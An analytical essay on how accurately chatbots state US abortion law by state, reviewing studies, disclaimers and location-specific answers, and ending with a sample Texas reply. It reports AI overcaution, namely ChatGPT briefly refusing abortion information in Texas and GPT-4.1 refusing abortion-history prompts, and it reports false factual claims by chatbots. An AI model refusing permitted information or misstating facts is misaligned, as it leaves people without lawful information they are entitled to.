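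More specific questions did not reliably produce better answers. The chatbots made the most errors on the waiting-period question that mentioned abortion and on the longest question about restrictions. However, mentioning abortion made the answers about waiting periods more complete, so a user who adds detail may get more of the relevant law along with more mistakes.

Only seven of the 36 sets of three answers (19%) were consistent. Under the study's strict rule, a set failed if the cited sources changed, even if the content did not. Gemini's three answers to the longest question about Pennsylvania had much the same meaning, but the set failed because the first cited six sources, the second none and the third one. No set for Alabama passed, mainly because Gemini kept changing its sources. Encarnación and Metaxa acknowledge that their rule might seem to make the score too low, but they think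 people who ask the same question should get the same sources. A change matters if one source is an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, but much less if the chatbot switches between the statute and an accurate summary of it. The share of users who would get conflicting accounts of the law is therefore probably well below 81%.

The researchers also had the chatbots answer four of the questions with only yes or no. Both scored 50% for Pennsylvania, perhaps because of how the researchers graded them. For Alabama, they marked any yes or no answer wrong on the two questions that didn't mention abortion, because whether a patient there has to wait for a D&C depends on why she needs it. If they did the same for Pennsylvania, a chatbot that answered only yes or no could not have scored more than 50%.

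### All fifty states

An unsigned draft analysis posted online covers every state and reports yes-or-no answers that OpenAI and Google models gave in March and April 2025. Most questions were about abortion after a sexual assault or at a particular week of pregnancy, and a few were about telemedicine or travel to another state. With web search on, about 74% of 37,200 answers matched state law.

The draft still contains reminders to finish parts of it, and its text and tables sometimes disagree. For strongly Republican states, for example, the text gives an accuracy of 64% and the table 54%. The figures here come from the tables, which are direct output from the analysis code:

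| Limit in spring 2025 | Correct answers, with search |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 52% |
| 22 weeks | 60% |
| Ban at every stage | 61% |
| 12 weeks | 76% |
| 18 weeks | 75% |
| 24 weeks, or viability | 75% |
| No limit | 94% |

In states with six-week limits, the models did barely better than chance, which would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Mistakes there can also be especially harmful. Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute gave Salon the example of a woman in Louisiana, who can still have an abortion in Florida or Georgia before six weeks. If a chatbot tells her at five weeks that Florida bans abortion, she may miss the deadline and have to travel much farther.

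Counting answers with and without search, OpenAI's model was right about Texas 79% of the time and Google's 51%. But OpenAI's model was right only 11% of the time about North Dakota and 24% about Wisconsin, two states where courts had recently changed what was legal. A judge struck down North Dakota's ban in September 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in November 2025. A chatbot that kept describing the ban as in force would have been wrong in April 2025 and right after the November ruling, without any update.

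Some of the apparent errors may come from the answer key. The models scored under 60% on questions about California, and 38% on those about assault, which the draft attributes to the state's complicated insurance rules. But those rules affect who pays for an abortion and don't determine whether it is legal. The models scored about 90% on Washington and Illinois, which also allow abortion until viability, so a mistake in the California key seems at least as likely an explanation.

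Questions that began "Can I" also got more correct answers than those that began "Is it", whatever the topic. When the researchers asked a model the same question three times, its answers differed in about 21% of cases. Answers were much more consistent than in the pilot, as one would expect when each answer was a single word and a change of source didn't count as a different answer.

### Whether the models were just saying "yes"

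Language models tend to agree with users, which might explain the high scores in states with no limit. Suppose a model has no information about abortion law and always answers "yes". If researchers ask it "Is abortion legal at ten weeks?" about every state, it will score 100% for New Jersey and 0% for Alabama.

The 50-state questions can be used to test this because nearly half were negative, so "yes" meant abortion was not allowed. The totals work out to 384 answers to affirmative questions and 360 to negative ones per state. A model that always answered "yes" would get about 52% right in a state with no limit and about 48% in a state with a ban. The real models scored 94% in states with no limit and 61% in states with a ban.

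A habit of answering "yes" could explain only a small part of the errors in states with bans. In states with no limit, about 41 of every 744 answers were wrong. Even if all 41 were mistaken "yes" answers to negative questions, the models still correctly answered "no" to at least 88% of those questions, so the habit could have decided at most about 12% of answers. In a state with a ban, a habit of that strength would make about 44 of the 384 answers to affirmative questions wrong. That is 6% of all answers, while the models got 39% wrong in those states.

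Another table in the draft almost certainly counts right and wrong answers to each kind of question, although its columns appear to count "yes" and "no" answers. The "yes" column adds up to 27,348, which is the number of correct answers in the whole set. If this reading is right, the models got 78% of affirmative questions right and 69% of negative ones. A mild tendency to say "yes" may explain part of this gap, but the models may also have misread the negative questions.

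A tendency to say abortion is allowed, however the question is worded, would fit the national figures better. If a model answered "allowed" on 40% of questions regardless of the law and answered the rest correctly, it would score 100% in states with no limit and about 60% in states with bans. But this doesn't explain the results in North Dakota, where abortion was legal in spring 2025 and OpenAI's model was nearly always wrong.

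A simpler explanation is that some states' laws are easier to apply. In New Jersey abortion is legal at eight weeks and at 28, whether or not the patient was assaulted. In a state with a six-week limit, the correct answer depends on the week in the question and any exception for rape. Difficulty can't explain everything, though, since a total ban with no rape exception is also simple.

The chatbots probably did badly on New Jersey because of how the pilot worded its questions. All the yes-or-no questions asked whether a restriction existed, so mistaken "yes" answers lowered New Jersey's score more than other states' scores. The pilot had no questions worded the other way, so its results can't show whether the chatbots tended to say "yes" or assumed that every state has a waiting period.

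### Old law and another state's law

Outdated text causes errors that are hard to spot because the law they state was once in force. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a user who asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, still governs challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. If a chatbot replies that restrictions are unconstitutional when they impose an undue burden, checking the citation would not expose the mistake, because the case is real and did set that rule. The user would also have to know that *Dobbs* overturned *Casey*. Taranukhin and Shwartz also count it as a failure if the chatbot refuses to answer because the subject is controversial, since a correct answer is available.

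A model can also attribute one state's law to another. Feng (2026) tested for this error in *Right Number, Wrong State?* using Medicaid income limits, which vary by state as abortion laws do. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three limits in each state and the District of Columbia, 153 in all, and asked each question twice. The models could not search the web and had little or no chance to reason before answering. When asked for the highest income at which a pregnant woman qualifies for coverage, Claude was correct 59% of the time and GPT 57%.

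Claude gave another state's value both times for 10 of the 153 limits, and GPT did so for 25. For example, GPT gave Maryland's pregnancy limit for Louisiana. A woman who relied on a limit that was too low might not apply for coverage she was entitled to.

Feng found that such substitutions are easy to overcount. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's value would give totals of 37 and 47, but many of these answers were the right state's own figure from an earlier year or calculated in another way. The limit Claude gave for parents in Oklahoma, for example, matched Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. The counts of 10 and 25 exclude such cases, and a stricter check against each state's records reduced them to 8 and 15. Some of the remaining matches may also be coincidences, because a match doesn't prove where the model got the number.

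Such mistakes would be harder to trace in answers about abortion because so many states share the same few limits. If a chatbot tells a woman in Phoenix that the limit is 15 weeks, it could be repeating Arizona's law from before March 2025 or Florida's from before May 2024. The 24-hour waiting period that ChatGPT invented for New Jersey is real in neighbouring Pennsylvania, but several other states have the same rule. The cause matters to developers because newer text should help with an outdated law but may not stop a model from mixing up two states.

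If the user gives no location, the model may also choose the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models infer the jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and that a wrong guess can still produce a fluent, plausible answer. A woman in Houston who asks in Spanish how long she has to decide about an abortion could get an accurate summary of Spain's law instead of Texas's.

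Models may also be less accurate about the laws of jurisdictions that people write about less. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested how well three models cite articles of the European Union's data protection law and of Saudi Arabia's. They got 94% to 100% of citations right for the European law but 6.5% to 40% for the Saudi one, where they usually gave a specific but wrong article number. A chatbot may likewise state Texas's abortion law much more accurately than El Salvador's, even though abortion law gets far more attention than data protection law.

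### How much web search helps

Searching made little difference to accuracy in the 50-state analysis, although it should correct outdated information about the law. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point overall, by about two points on questions about assault, and by 0.2 points on questions about the number of weeks.

Search lowered the accuracy of answers about telemedicine from 82.5% to 65.5%. The sample was small, with 200 combinations of two question wordings, two companies' models and 50 states. The 17-point drop is unlikely to be just random variation between answers, but a third wording might have given a different result.

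Part of the drop may reflect the difference between law and practical access. A model that searches for telehealth abortion in Alabama may find Plan C's page, which explains that clinicians elsewhere mail pills to the state. If the model then answers "yes", it correctly reports that a woman can get the pills, but its answer doesn't match an answer key based on Alabama law.

This can't be the whole explanation, because search also lowered accuracy by about six points in a group of states with protective laws, where legality and availability mostly match. Search results there may include national news about bans, or pages about a neighbouring state. Results can also mix articles from before and after a court ruling. In spring 2025, a search for North Dakota could return a 2023 report on the new ban and a 2024 report on the ruling against it. Each was correct when published, but the model had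 to identify which one still applied.

A state government page or a current tracker would resolve many of these conflicts, so the effect of search depends on which pages the model finds and whether it checks their dates. The test used models from early 2025, and newer ones may do both better.

### ChatGPT's answers about Texas in December 2025

Briefly in early December 2025, ChatGPT answered "How can I get an abortion in Texas?" with "I'm sorry — I can't help you plan or facilitate an abortion". It added that this applied especially to help that might break local laws. A few days later it offered what it described as up-to-date, practical information on the law, the user's options and sources of support. Mashable's *Abortion resources, and sometimes misinformation, proliferate on ChatGPT* (2025) reports both answers. Abortion-rights groups that monitor the chatbot had not seen such a curt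 reply to that question a month earlier.

The change came around the time HB 7, the Texas law that allows lawsuits against pill suppliers, took effect. Mashable suggests that ChatGPT may have given more weight to news about HB 7 than to other states' shield laws. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI's safety rules handled the new law crudely, or that the reply was a fluke. OpenAI did not respond to Mashable's questions before publication.

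HB 7 created new legal risks for suppliers, which justified some change in the answer but not a refusal to tell a woman her options. When someone asked ChatGPT to check whether anyone had reported receiving pills in the last 30 days, it wrongly answered that nobody had. It may have found no such report, but that is weak evidence because people in Texas have good reasons not to post one.

*Is ChatGPT Anti-Abortion?* (2025), in the newsletter *Abortion, Every Day*, which supports abortion rights, recommended Mashable's article to readers. The refusals soon stopped and ChatGPT went on to name support services, so the episode is poor evidence that ChatGPT is anti-abortion and better evidence that its answers can change sharply within days for reasons users can't see.

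*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports a similar change, based on repeatedly giving OpenAI's models the same prompts. The researchers concluded that the models had probably started to flag more abortion content, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy. When they ran some prompts 100 times each, GPT-4.1 refused the prompt on "History of abortion" every time and the prompt on "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times.

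Differences between accounts make such changes harder to track. Plan C told Mashable that ChatGPT gives logged-in users with a chat history different information from users who are logged out. A journalist who tests the chatbot while logged out may therefore see a better or worse answer than a woman in Houston who is logged in.

### Research tools made for lawyers

Companies also sell AI legal research tools to lawyers. Magesh (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, gave false or unsupported information in 17% to 33% of their answers. They did so less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but more often than their marketing implied.

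Newer versions of AI legal research tools can survey all 50 states at once, which is close to what a chatbot needs to do for abortion law. Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested two of them in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers had compiled over several months. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to develop, got 83%.

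| | Correct answers | Share of existing laws found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool tended to answer "yes". It found nearly all the existing laws but also reported 596 that the answer key did not list. Lexis+ AI missed most of the existing laws. In a survey of abortion law, a tool like Westlaw's would report waiting periods that do not exist, while one like Lexis+ AI would miss real ones and wrongly indicate that patients could have an abortion the same day.

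Some of these errors were actually mistakes in the answer key. For example, STARA found programmes in five states that help unemployed people start a business, which the government lawyers had missed. Corrections like this raised its accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial tools' scores might also be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

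STARA did well partly because its designers kept each provision together with its definitions, exceptions and cross-references. That would help with abortion law too, where the definition of "abortion" may exclude miscarriage care and an exception may be in a different section from the ban. But a tool that uses only statutes would miss court orders that block them. In Wyoming, it could have reported a six-week limit that a court had already suspended.

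### Newer models

The pilot and the 50-state analysis used models that are now old, but tests of newer models on other subjects give some idea of what has improved. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots on US voting rules, which also differ by state. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12% could have seriously misled a voter, and most of the other flawed answers left out something useful, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate, specific and complete. Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

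Abortion is probably a harder subject for chatbots than voting. Election officials in every state publish the voting rules and want voters to find them, but no office in Texas publishes a guide to getting an abortion, and many of the pages about it come from groups that want to help or dissuade the reader. A model that answers 89% of voting questions well could still do much worse on abortion, particularly in the week after a court ruling.

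Newer models can also overlook a state ban. Betting on elections is a misdemeanour in Texas, but Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) found in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* that chatbots from all the leading providers linked directly to websites that take such bets. The sites' operators argue that federal law overrides state gambling bans, so a link is not necessarily advice to break the law. But a Texan who follows it should know that the state considers the bet a crime. A year earlier, ChatGPT had briefly refused to help with abortion in Texas because of local law. How much a chatbot considers state law seems to depend on the subject as well as the law.

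Accuracy matters more as chatbots more often apply the law to a user's own case. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models on 65 legal problems and counted how often they gave the kind of advice that US states reserve for lawyers. The models gave such advice in 58% of 26,910 answers, and newer models gave it more often. When the question named a jurisdiction, 21 of the 23 models gave it more often, typically by about four percentage points. The audit did not measure whether the advice was correct. A woman has to name her state to get a correct answer, but doing so may also get her more definite advice from a model that has the state's law wrong.

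## Disclaimers, warnings and refusals, and the case for fitting them to the user's location

A chatbot that may be wrong about a state's law can qualify its answer in several ways. These qualifications give the user different information, though people often call them all disclaimers. The table lists five possible replies to "Can I get abortion pills online?"

| | What it tells the user | Example |
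|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The limits of the speaker | "I'm an AI, not a doctor or a lawyer, and this isn't legal advice." |
| Warning about risk | A harm she could suffer, and how to avoid it | "Some websites sell weak pills, so use a service where a clinician prescribes them." |
| Location condition | How the answer changes with her jurisdiction | "In New Jersey a local clinician can mail them to you. Texas forbids that, but clinicians in other states mail pills there." |
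| Hedge | That the speaker is unsure | "You might be able to, but the rules are complicated and vary from place to place." |
| Refusal | That no answer is coming | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |

The disclaimer applies to every answer the chatbot gives, so it can't help a woman tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Stating the location where an answer applies lets her check whether it fits her situation. A hedge that the law varies by place doesn't give her the rule for any of those places.

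A chatbot that discusses an unsettled legal question should admit the uncertainty and say exactly what is uncertain. For example, it isn't settled whether a New York court would help a Texan collect damages from a New York doctor. If the chatbot says only that "the legal situation is uncertain", a woman in Houston may think she could go to prison for taking abortion pills.

Refusals can mislead as well. In December 2025, when ChatGPT briefly declined to help with an abortion in Texas and mentioned local laws, a reader could easily have concluded that she had no lawful option, although she could have travelled to New Mexico. The fuller answer that users got a few days later included the line, as quoted by Mashable, "This isn't legal advice, but it's accurate based on current laws". The claim of accuracy undoes the disclaimer, and "current" has no date attached.

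### How often chatbots qualify their answers

In the pilot study of abortion law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, Encarnación and Metaxa found that 76% of the 108 long answers suggested consulting a health or legal professional and 11% contained hedges. They had not planned to count either, but noticed the pattern while marking the answers.

The hedges were too rare to alert users to mistakes. About 37 of the answers were incorrect and about 12 contained a hedge. Even if every hedge had been in an incorrect answer, at least 25 incorrect answers would have had none.

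How useful it is to tell a user to "talk to a healthcare provider" depends on where the user lives. A doctor in New Jersey can prescribe abortion pills or refer the user to a clinic, but a doctor in Alabama can't lawfully do either for an ordinary abortion in the state, and may be wary of discussing it. Encarnación and Metaxa suggest that uncertain answers may not be ideal when people ask about the legality of something as sensitive as abortion, and they want to study what happens when a chatbot does or doesn't recommend an expert.

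Disclaimers in the narrow sense, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", have almost vanished from medical answers. In the spring of 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*) asked each of a range of models 500 medical questions, three times per question. They found such disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

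The size of the fall depends on which models and questions the researchers chose. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and it gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Among the 2024 models, the rate was 57.2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But rates also fell within single companies. Google's fell to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's fell from 16.5% with GPT-4 to zero with GPT-4.5.

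This is compatible with the pilot's 76%, because Sharma and her co-authors did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also had no category for reproductive health, and they accessed the models through the developer interface, whereas the pilot used the ordinary chat window.

Developers have released newer models since both studies. Given the trend, formal disclaimers are probably rare in medical answers in 2026, although a legal question about Texas still prompted one from ChatGPT in late 2025. Neither study measured how often chatbots explain that an answer depends on the user's state.

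### Whether readers take any notice

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The disclaimers would help only if people read them and changed what they do as a result.

The most recent experiment is weak evidence either way. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small type, and placement made no statistically significant difference.

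But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when the text had no disclaimer, so the ratings are a poor measure of influence. Most participants were also highly educated, and none was using a chatbot to make a decision of their own.

In the comments, one participant felt that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and trusted the information more as a result. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. A few comments can't show how common the reaction is, but it makes sense, because people often trust a doctor more if she admits what she doesn't know. However, a doctor does this about particular questions, whereas a standard disclaimer appears whether or not the chatbot has the facts right.

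The evidence that hedges change behaviour is better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

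A woman who asks about abortion law may find such doubt harder to use. If a chatbot says only that it isn't sure whether her state's limit is six or twelve weeks, she has to look it up elsewhere without knowing where. The chatbot would help more by telling her which fact to check and who would know it. Neither experiment tested messages fitted to the user's location, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence and argument.

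### Rewarding a chatbot for asking

When a user leaves out something important, the best reply is sometimes to ask for it. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, gives credit for this under context-seeking, one of its seven themes. Another theme, global health, covers whether advice suits the user's part of the world. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for the test's 5,000 health conversations, with positive points for what a good reply should include and negative points for what it should avoid.

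HealthBench scores a model on each conversation by dividing the points it earns by the most it could earn, so a long, thorough reply can score well even if the model failed to ask a question it should have asked. That may be reasonable for advice about a cough, but if a woman asks how long she has left to get an abortion, a thorough reply about the wrong state is worse than a short question about where she is. HealthBench also tests health advice, so a good score doesn't show that a model would ask for her state before describing the law.

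Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a stricter way to grade legal answers, in which graders check whether each important claim has legal warrant. A claim has warrant if there is a legal source that exists, supports the claim, applies in the user's jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force that the answer gives it.

A claim about abortion can fail any of the last four conditions even if its source is real. A chatbot that cites Florida's old 15-week law as current is out of date. If it cites Illinois law to a student in Nashville, the law doesn't apply where she is. If it presents Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence on interstate travel as a Supreme Court ruling, it overstates the authority of one justice's opinion.

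To show how the marking would work, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions, including whether *Casey*'s undue-burden test still applies in 2026.

| | What the answer states | Do its claims have warrant? | Is it the right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, restrictions that impose an undue burden are unconstitutional. | No | No |
| Refusal | Constitutional law is too controversial to summarise. | Yes | No |
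| Warranted | No, *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* and *Casey*, though state rules may differ. | Yes | Yes |

The refusal passes the first check because its only factual claim, that constitutional law is controversial, is true. A test that counted only false statements would rate it as highly as the warranted answer. For this reason, Taranukhin and Shwartz score the type of response separately. They give credit for answering, narrowing the answer to what the sources support, asking for a missing fact, warning, abstaining from a particular conclusion, and correcting a false premise. A good reply may do several of these.

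Some mistakes would cancel or limit that credit. On a high-risk question, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law scores zero for its response. A chatbot that invented a gestational limit, for example, would not regain the credit by then asking for the user's state. Credit is also capped for a reply that asks a useful question but overclaims, and for one that refuses everything when it could have answered in part.

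Because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 answers themselves, the exercise shows how the marking would work but not how often chatbots fail. In their warranted answer about *Casey*, "State rules may differ" is close to a hedge because it doesn't mention any state's rule. It would be useful if it added, for example, that Missouri's constitution protects abortion until viability while Texas bans it.

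A better model for abortion questions is the answer a chatbot should give a tenant who asks how many days he has to file a claim because his landlord won't repair the heating. The chatbot should offer to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, but ask where he lives and when he gave notice before stating a deadline.

### The case for location conditions

Proponents of location conditions argue that the right answer varies by place, and that many users don't know how. A chatbot can find out where the user is, or cover several cases. Proponents also argue that a user who knows how her location affects the answer will make a better decision, and that telling her takes little effort. People have raised serious objections to most of these claims.

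The answers to legal questions about abortion vary by state. On November 16, 2026, KFF's map showed 13 states with full bans, 11 with limits between six and 22 weeks, and 26 with a limit near viability or none.

Practical answers vary less by state than legal ones. The warning signs of a haemorrhage are the same everywhere, and clinicians will mail pills to most US addresses, so a woman in Houston and one in Newark can both probably get them online. What a chatbot should tell each woman differs on who can prescribe, whether a friend who helps takes a legal risk, and whether there is a clinic nearby if something goes wrong. If a chatbot added a paragraph of state law to every reply about cramps, users would soon learn to skip it. Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a sensible test, which treats a legal claim as important if a reasonable person might act differently because of it. By that test, an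 answer needs a location condition when a user asks whether her sister can order the pills for her, but not when she asks how long the bleeding will last.

There is also good evidence that many women don't know the law where they live. The 19th reported that in early 2023, 47% of women in states with bans and 44% in states that protected abortion were unsure whether they could legally get mifepristone. About another one in ten women in the states that protected abortion wrongly thought they could not. KFF's *Women's Health Survey*, which surveyed 4,688 women and 1,148 men in March and April 2026, found that 40% of women of reproductive age in states with limits between six and 12 weeks wouldn't know where to go for an abortion or where to find information.

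The sentence "abortion laws vary by state" tells most users nothing new, because most American women have probably heard that some states ban abortion, and anyone who types "in Texas" clearly knows that the state matters. But a woman can know this without knowing her own state's law, so a condition that says what that law is can still inform her. People are also uncertain about the law in states that protect abortion, and a vague reminder about bans could make a woman in New Jersey less sure of something she is free to do.

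### Wrong law, fear, and law before care

It is less certain that fitting warnings to the user's location improves decisions. If the chatbot has the law wrong, naming the state makes the mistake more convincing, because a statement like "in Wyoming the limit is six weeks" sounds as if someone has already checked it. A general hedge at least encourages the user to check the law.

Even careful human sources have trouble keeping up with changes in abortion law. KFF published *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026), a brief on the mifepristone case, on May 6 and had to revise it on May 14, the day the Supreme Court extended its order. On November 16, KFF's map still showed a six-week limit for Wyoming, which conflicted with the Guttmacher Institute's table, so a chatbot could find either limit on a reputable site.

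Giving the date of the source would help in both cases. A chatbot that writes "as of today" above a law it learned two years ago makes the error worse. AJMC (2026), a US medical news site, handled the mifepristone case well in August by explaining that clinicians could still mail the pills, but under a temporary order rather than a final ruling. A reader who returned to that page in December would know to check whether the order still applied. For Wyoming, a chatbot that finds both sources should report the disagreement and tell the woman to call a clinic before she assumes she is too late.

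Accurate legal information can also do harm if it frightens someone out of a choice she is free to make. During the episode in early December 2025, ChatGPT often used the words "risky", "uncertain" and "unsettled" about abortion access in Texas. Mashable asks whether legal caveats like these might worsen the stigma around abortion. Hayley McMahon, the abortion researcher who tested ChatGPT in 2024, told the site that there is too little research to know what effect such differences in wording have.

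According to figures from Women on Web, which provides abortion pills in many countries, visitors who come to its site from ChatGPT complete consultations for pills at higher rates than those who come from Google, Facebook or Reddit. This is indirect evidence that chatbots don't put off most of the people they send there. But the comparison leaves out any woman a chatbot frightened away before she reached the site, and people who have already discussed their options with a chatbot may just be closer to a decision.

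More precise wording could prevent some of the fear. "Abortion is illegal in Texas" leaves a woman to guess who could be punished. "Texas bans abortion, but its abortion laws don't punish the patient" is just as true and less alarming. The second wording also makes it easier to explain why her friend shouldn't order the pills for her.

I Need an A, the abortion-finding site, has found that chatbots consistently give local laws first, often without the wider context. Nedjma Benzekri of Women First Digital, which builds online tools for people who want an abortion or contraception, told Mashable that a user in Nigeria may get only legal information, while a user in a less restrictive country learns how to get care. If this pattern is common, chatbots are giving the least practical help to women who already have few options.

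A chatbot can usually avoid this by giving the options first and then the law that affects them. Sometimes, though, the law should come first because it determines what the user has to do today. A woman in Florida who is five weeks pregnant needs to know about the six-week limit and the 24-hour wait before she reads a comparison of methods.

If/When/How and its partners would prefer that chatbots not answer legal questions at all. In their guide, they tell people to get legal advice from trained lawyers instead of AI, which can't assess personal risk. But they also fault Gemini for leaving out pills by mail. These positions are consistent if a chatbot describes the law and the options but leaves assessing individual risk to a lawyer. For example, it can explain that HB 7 lets people sue someone who supplies the pills, but it shouldn't tell an immigrant with a vengeful former partner that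 she faces no risk.

### The complaint that practical detail helps people evade the law

Opponents of abortion object to location-specific help for a different reason. In *Read ChatGPT's Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Le Mahieu (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what it would tell a 14-year-old girl in Tennessee who wanted an abortion without her parents' knowledge. ChatGPT's suggestions included crossing state lines. Advice to minors raises separate questions, but the objection applies to adults too.

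Tennessee's legislature banned abortion because it wanted to protect fetuses. From this point of view, a chatbot that recognises the ban and then lists the ways around it does harm by making the ban less effective, and it does more harm the more closely it tailors its answer to Tennessee.

Part of the reply is that an adult may lawfully travel to a clinic in another state, so calling this evasion assumes that Tennessee's law should apply to her there. But this argument doesn't work for pills by mail, because Tennessee's ban and other states' shield laws conflict over them.

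A chatbot could describe that conflict accurately without explaining how to hide the parcel from the police. Opponents can fairly object that the description itself provides most of the help, since a woman who learns that clinicians mail pills to Tennessee can find such a clinician within minutes. Supporters can also fairly argue that leaving it out would give her a false picture of what happens in her state. The two sides disagree about whether abortion bans deserve support, and no caveat will resolve that disagreement.

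Still, opponents have some reason to prefer an answer fitted to the user's location over a bare "yes", because it tells her that her state bans abortion and that someone who helps her may be liable. A chatbot that mentions only the websites leaves out both facts.

### Asking, inferring, or answering by category of state

A chatbot can fit its answer to the user's location in three ways. One is to ask the user, which will usually identify the right state if the question is where she will take the abortion pills. But some users will leave when asked, and a woman worried about her privacy may not want to answer.

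Inferring the location takes none of the user's time, but approximate location data can be wrong for people who are travelling, who use software that hides their location, or who live near a border. Indiana bans abortion, but a woman in Hammond, Indiana, may appear to be just across the state line in Chicago, where it is legal until viability. If the chatbot replies "Yes, it's legal until viability", she can't tell that it guessed her location. Adding "I'm assuming you're in Illinois" would let her correct the mistake.

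A chatbot can cover every user at once by explaining what happens in states with bans, in states with early limits and elsewhere. The user doesn't have to reveal anything, but she has more to read and must know which group her state belongs to. If the chatbot names the states in each group, it also has to keep the lists correct. KFF's page, for example, gives a total of 17 states with limits near viability but names 16.

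The best way to group states depends on the user's question. KFF groups them by gestational limit, which suits a woman who asks how long she has to get an abortion. If she asks "Can I get abortion pills online?", it matters more whether her state allows telehealth abortion. Florida, for example, forbids telehealth abortion even before its six-week limit.

A chatbot could also combine these methods by giving a short answer by category and then asking for the user's state, so that a user who leaves at that point still has some information. If she has already said where she is, the chatbot does not need to ask.

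### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how to weigh the drawbacks of asking one extra question against the benefits.

Suppose 1,000 women ask a chatbot how long they have to get an abortion, and none of them names a state. If the chatbot infers the state, it gets 100 of them wrong. For 40 of those 100, the time limit in the inferred state differs from the limit in their own, and 10 of the 40 act on the wrong limit without checking and lose a week each.

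If the chatbot asks for the user's state before answering, only 10 women get the wrong state's answer, perhaps because they give their parents' address. By the same proportions, one of them acts on it and loses a week. But 30 women leave when asked, and each loses a day finding the answer elsewhere. If the chatbot gives a short answer that lists states by category before it asks, 20 of those 30 find their state in it and lose no time.

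| Invented numbers, for 1,000 users | Infer the state | Ask first | Answer by category, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who get the wrong state's answer | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Users who act on it and lose a week | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Days lost through wrong answers | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Users who leave at the question | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Days lost by users who leave | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Total days lost | 70 | 37 | 17 |

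The time it takes to answer the question hardly matters. At ten seconds each, the whole group spends less than three hours on it.

On these assumptions, asking first is better than inferring, but the result could easily change. Inferring would lose fewer days if more than 63 of the 1,000 women left when asked, or if the chatbot inferred the wrong state for fewer than about 53 of them. A developer could measure both numbers.

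A count of days also treats every day as equal. For a woman who is five weeks pregnant, a week's delay is a nuisance in New Jersey, but in Florida it can end her chance of a legal abortion in the state. If a wrong answer delayed users by two weeks on average, the totals would be 140 days for inferring and 44 for asking first. When a wrong answer does more harm, asking first is justified even if it drives more users away.

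### Model answers for December 5, 2026

These possible replies to "Can I get abortion pills online?" give the practical answer first, then the law, and include the dates of their sources. The Texas reply is for a user who has named her state.

> Yes, people in Texas do get abortion pills online. Clinicians in other states prescribe them through an online form and mail them. Plan C, which supports abortion rights, lists services that charge $150 or less and deliver within a week. The US label for mifepristone covers the first ten weeks, counted from the first day of your last period. If you take the pills and soak two large pads an hour for two hours in a row, you need emergency care. You could also travel to a state where abortion is legal, such as New Mexico. Texas bans abortion unless your life or health is in serious danger. Its abortion laws don't punish you for taking the pills, although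 police have occasionally investigated patients. Someone who orders them for you could be sued for at least $100,000 under HB 7, which The Texas Tribune has explained in detail. KFF's map of November 16, 2026 shows the ban, and Perrone of the Associated Press reported on October 7 that the Supreme Court had blocked changes to the rules on mailing mifepristone for now. Either could change, so it's worth checking before you order. How many weeks is it since your last period started, and would you be ordering for yourself?

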